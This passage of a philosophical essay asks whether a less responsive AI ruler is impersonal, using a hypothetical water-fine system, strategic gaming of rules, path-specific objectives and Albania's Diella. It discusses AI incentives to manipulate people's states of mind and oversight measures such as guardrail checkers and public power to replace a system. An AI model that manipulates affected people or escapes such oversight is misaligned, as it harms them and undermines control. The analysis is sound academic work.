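Some later legislation takes a similar approach. Since January 2026, Californian law has prevented defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable. The European Union has been less consistent. Maas discusses a proposed directive that would have helped victims prove that an AI system had harmed them, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. A revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must implement by December 2026, covers software and eases the burden of proof in some complex cases, but it compensates people for injury,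 damaged property and lost data, not for fines. The tenant would probably do better to appeal against the fine as an unlawful administrative decision. Laws on indirect discrimination also look at effects, but they generally protect characteristics such as race and sex, not the type of home someone lives in.

Even with a suitable law, she might be unable to prove her case. Maas notes that the harms of digital systems often show up only in statistics, so it is hard to tell whether a system discriminated against a particular person or just made an unlucky error. Suppose version C fines 20 of every 100 houses and 30 of every 100 flats in a month. If the flats had been treated like the houses, about 20 would still have been fined, so 10 of the 30 fines are due to the difference in treatment. Each fined tenant has a one-in-three chance of being among those 10. A court that required each tenant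 to show that she was more likely than not to be among them would reject all 30 claims, although 10 of the tenants would not have been fined if they had lived in houses.

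## Whether a less responsive AI ruler would be impersonal

If responsiveness makes an AI ruler's power resemble a will, removing that responsiveness should leave something like necessity. We can test this on version C, the system that learned to fine the valley's flats, by removing one part of its responsiveness at a time and asking what would change for a tenant in one of those flats.

### Withholding personal data

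Suppose the authority gives version C only the valley's total use instead of readings from each household meter. Just deleting the labels "house" and "flat" would not be enough, because version C could still learn from the meters which households respond to fines. With only the total, it has to treat everyone alike, and it fines everyone because that saves more than sending everyone letters. This makes people in the houses worse off without helping the tenant.

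But she now has almost no influence over the policy, because the total would fall by only 15 litres if she stopped saving water altogether. She therefore has no reason to change her water use to sway the system. The ruler still responds to the valley as a whole. If each of the 200 households saved 5 litres less under fines, the total saving would drop from 2,300 litres a day to 1,300. Letters save 1,400, so the system would go back to sending letters, and a determined residents' association might be able to arrange this. A ruler without personal data can therefore be close to impersonal towards each person and still respond to all of them together.

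The price is that it can't make allowances for anyone's needs, such as those of a patient on home dialysis.

### One published rule

Next, the authority replaces the learned policy with a rule that anyone can read: a household pays £10 for each day it uses more than 300 litres. The tenant now knows what a long bath will cost before she runs it.

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Free to Optimize*, a blog post about living alongside a far more powerful AI, gives a reason to value a less responsive ruler even if the ruler is kind. He argues that the purpose of law is to provide a predictable environment in which people can improve their own futures. Suppose an AI forecasts that a man will earn $999,750 and gives him $250 so that he has at least $1,000,000. If the AI would have made up any shortfall, his work made no difference to what he ended up with. On the view Yudkowsky seems to favour, an AI that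 gave the man $1,000,000 whatever he earned would interfere less, although its gift would be 4,000 times as large.

| The man earns | Total if the AI makes up the shortfall | Total if the AI gives everyone $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

The AI that gives $250 acts once, before the man starts work, and then leaves. According to the post, he would not end up with only the $250 if he did nothing, because the AI would have foreseen his idleness and given him the full million. So a ruler that never reacts to what people do can still leave them little control if it has already planned for what they will do.

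Yudkowsky's remedy is a world with better background rules, stable and understandable enough for people to use, and no "meddling gods" beyond that. He observes that people don't pray to gravity to ignore their aeroplanes, because they understand how it works and know that it doesn't adapt to anyone's needs. A commenter on the post objected that the improvements people want might require rules so complicated that they amounted to an intelligence. People might then cope better with something that seemed like a person, since they are used to reasoning about persons. Yudkowsky says that modern legal systems do badly by his standard because nobody can know all the regulations. The vast catalogue of commands that personalized law might need would also do badly, though the £10 rule does well.

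### Gaming the rule

People can also use a published rule in ways its makers did not want. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that considers how many books applicants have at home, because that number correlates with academic success. Once parents know this, they can fill an attic with unread books.

In the paper's model, a player called Jury publishes a rule $f$, which gives each applicant +1 for acceptance or −1 for rejection. A player called Contestant then changes the applicant's features from $x$ to

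$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_y \,\big[f(y) - c(x,y)\big],$$

where $c(x,y)$ is the cost of the change. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so Contestant changes a rejected applicant's features only if that costs less than 2.

Suppose the water authority wants to give extra water, worth £100 a year, to households that grow a lot of their own food. It sets the threshold at 10 square metres of vegetable beds. Each extra square metre costs £20 to dig, so a household will dig if it needs less than 5 more to qualify.

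| Beds before the rule | If the rule requires 10 m² | If the rule requires 15 m² |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m² | Digging would cost £120; no extra water | Digging would cost £220; no extra water |
| 6 m² | Digs for £80; gets the water | Digging would cost £180; no extra water |
| 8 m² | Digs for £40; gets the water | Digging would cost £140; no extra water |
| 12 m² | Gets the water | Digs for £60; gets the water |

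Under the first rule, two households get water that the authority did not mean them to have. The second rule denies them that water, but the only household that grows enough food has to spend £60 on beds it doesn't need.

This model also gives less reason to think that a fixed rule is an indifferent one. Jury has to commit to its rule before Contestant responds, so its best rule allows for what people will do to get round it. The 15-metre rule is public, applies to everyone and need never change. But before fixing it, the authority predicted how households would react and chose the rule accordingly, so they still face a strategic environment, unlike in a drought.

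Rules that anticipate gaming can work well. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and found that it classified more accurately than a standard method even when there was only a little gaming. They also give an efficient way to find a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple structure, as the cost of digging does. For costs in general, they prove that finding even a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the intractability result to local optima, rules that no small change would improve.

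An authority that can't find a rule people are unable to game might keep its criteria secret. Hardt and colleagues object that secrets leak and that outsiders can often work out a rule from its results, though they accept that some tasks may require secrecy. If the criteria were secret, the tenant could no longer tell what a bath would cost, as she could when they were published.

### Freezing the policy

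A published rule may still change every time households find a way round it. If the authority freezes the £10 rule, the tenant no longer has to wonder whether her behaviour this summer will lead to a harsher rule for her next year. She can stop trying to manage the system, which removes much of what Rousseau disliked about depending on a master.

A frozen rule keeps its purpose and the predictions about people that went into it. It can also outlast the conditions it suited. If a second reservoir gives the valley plenty of water, people will still pay £10 for using more than 300 litres. Gravity has no purpose, so it can't go out of date in this way. The people paying the fines can reasonably ask why nobody repeals the obsolete rule, even though it may start to look like a brute fact.

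Freezing is also a blunt remedy if the main worry is that a system will change people to serve its own objective. When version C's score covered a whole year, fines scored 159 and letters 144, because early fines made a household anxious about money and later fines then saved more. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a way to train a system without giving it an incentive to change people like this. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what condition it should be in and deliberate influence could easily harm it. A person's political beliefs might be an example.

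Their method rewards an action only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part. Designers estimate how that part would develop under some default behaviour, then calculate the reward as if it had developed that way whatever the system did. In the valley, they might assume that a calm household stays calm. Every fine then counts as saving 8 litres, so a year of fines scores 12 × 8 = 96. Letters still score 144, so the system sends letters.

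In one of the paper's examples, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path brings a reward of 1. The short path would bring 10, but someone is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes them into the river. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person will stay on the path, so it takes the long path. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, this agent takes the short path.

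This last detail matters a good deal to the tenant. Suppose someone loses their job and becomes anxious about money. A fine now saves 15 litres, and a letter still saves 12. If the system takes people's state of mind as it finds it, it will send the fine. It then takes advantage of anxiety that is already there, even though it has no incentive to make anyone anxious.

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision through that outcome to its reward. Path-specific training removes such paths from the objective, so on their definition the system would not intend to make anyone anxious, though it would still respond to people's anxiety. The training therefore removes one of the more troubling signs of a will but leaves most of the system's responsiveness.

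Unintended influence can also do harm. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommender whose users became more interested in whatever topics it showed them. The method reduced the drift in users' preferences compared with ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not eliminate it. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift. The method is safe only where accidental influence is unlikely to do damage, which the researchers say is hard to prove. It also requires designers to model whatever they want to protect. Version C has no record of anyone's anxiety, so the authority would have to collect more information about its households to protect their feelings this way.

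Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose going further and building AI that is not an agent at all. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals in it. It could also act as a guardrail by checking what AI agents propose to do. Bengio founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea, which appears to have remained a research project in 2026. Bengio and colleagues complain that the leading companies are concentrating on agents.

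In the valley, a Scientist AI might estimate how a fine would affect a tenant's water use and finances, but something else would have to decide whether to impose it. If an official decided, she would depend on that official. If the authority blocked every fine with more than a 5% chance of causing serious hardship, she would depend on whoever chose the 5% threshold. She could therefore be subject to another person's will even if the AI had none of its own.

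### Refusing appeals

Finally, the authority could refuse to hear appeals. Tears, eloquence and connections would then be useless, as they are against the tutor's "wall of brass", and a family that couldn't write a good letter would do as well as one with a lawyer. But the authority's mistakes would also go uncorrected.

A less responsive AI ruler could correct some unreasonable fines without giving anyone discretion. If a jammed meter shows 900 litres when a family used 250, a technician can test the meter by a published procedure and correct the reading. The rule doesn't change, and the result depends on the meter, not on how the family pleads its case. But if the family really did use 900 litres to put out a fire in a neighbour's shed, the test would confirm the reading and the absurd fine would stand.

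Aristotle discusses this kind of case in Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Laws have to be general, he says, and on some matters no general statement is right every time. He attributes this difficulty to the variety of human affairs, not to a fault in the law or the lawgiver. Equity means correcting the law in such cases by deciding as the lawgiver would have if he had been there. Aristotle compares it to the lead measuring rule that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the shape of a stone.

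In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle adds that equity involves forgiving human weakness. The family that fought the fire needs only a better rule. But a widow who forgot and left a tap running on the day of the funeral is asking for mercy, because no sensible lawgiver would have written an exception for forgetfulness.

The authority could publish an exception for fires, and another for burst pipes, but by Aristotle's reasoning it would never complete the list. Somebody has to judge any case the list omits, and the family then depends on that person's judgement. If the authority gave this job to a language model, the result might also depend on how long the family kept arguing.

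Like a drought, the authority's system makes no exception for people who fight fires. Refusing appeals makes the system behave more like nature, but it also gives people a complaint they never have against nature, because the authority could listen and has decided not to. Rousseau's child accepts the answer "There is none left" if he believes it, but the family can see water in the reservoir and would not believe it.

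### Albania's AI minister

Albania's government has presented an AI official as beyond influence. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that an AI system called Diella would be a minister and oversee public procurement. He said it would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) quotes his later remark to *The New York Times* that technology has no friends, accepts no coffee and doesn't fear reprisals. He added that fair dealing is hard to achieve in "a country of cousins".

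Diella has had little chance to prove him right. It began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use the government's online services. Shehu (2026) reports in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that it was technically still a chatbot in February 2026, and quotes an IT expert who knew of no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. According to 24 Orë's *“IA do të jetë ndryshim loje”, Rama nga Parisi* (2026), Rama still described procurement run entirely by AI as an aim in November 2026. So Diella does not yet seem to be an AI ruler, and nobody can say how well it would resist influence if it became one.

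The agency AKSHI developed and runs Diella. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, some of it in cash hidden in wine boxes. The agency's director and deputy director faced charges by August 2026, though prosecutors had not indicted anyone. The tenders did not include Diella's own development.

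These are allegations, but they illustrate a gap in Rama's argument. He may be right that nobody can win over a machine by taking it out for coffee, but people can still try that with the officials who run it. Companies that bid for contracts can also be threatened, even if the machine can't be. Prosecutors suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders.

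The government's latest plans would not make the system's decisions as immovable as Rousseau's wall of brass. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that Rama announced a second procurement system, Gjoni, and said that, in contrast to early statements about the plan, anyone with concerns would be able to check the process manually. He hoped people would come to believe there were rightful winners and deserving losers. This is close to the patience Rousseau expected people to show towards necessity, but Rama expects it only after the losers have checked every page. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that, under the same plans, Diella would manage a virtual file on each business. This would spare bidders some paperwork and give the system more information about them.

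Diella's position also depends on people outside the government. The actor Anila Bisha sued over the avatar's use of her face and voice and asked a court to suspend the avatar. The court refused to do so immediately but allowed the case to proceed.

### The power to unfreeze

Somebody has to decide to freeze a rule, and usually somebody can unfreeze it. The decision to freeze doesn't by itself make the rule personal, since people choose every human law. The power to unfreeze is a more serious problem. If the officials can lift the £10 rule for one flat and restore it the next day, freezing protects the tenant from the machine but not from the officials. On Pettit's account, she is subject to their power even if they never use it.

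Engineers could try to lock the rule permanently. Rousseau thought that laws would create dependence on things if no human power could break them, and a machine with no override might come closer to this than any statute. But a permanent lock would preserve the fine for fighting fires and the limit that no longer serves a purpose. It would also bind only the software, so whoever controlled the dam could still bypass the valves.

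The authority could instead make the rule difficult, but not impossible, to change. It might have to give a year's notice and win a vote of the households, and it could not change the rule for one household alone. Officials could then fix a bad rule but would find it hard to use that power against a particular tenant. Pettit holds that power does not dominate the people it affects if they properly control it.

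The households could have that protection without a fixed rule. If they could limit what version C may do, inspect its decisions and replace it, the tenant might be less exposed to anyone's will than under a fixed rule that one official could rewrite, even if version C adapted every day.
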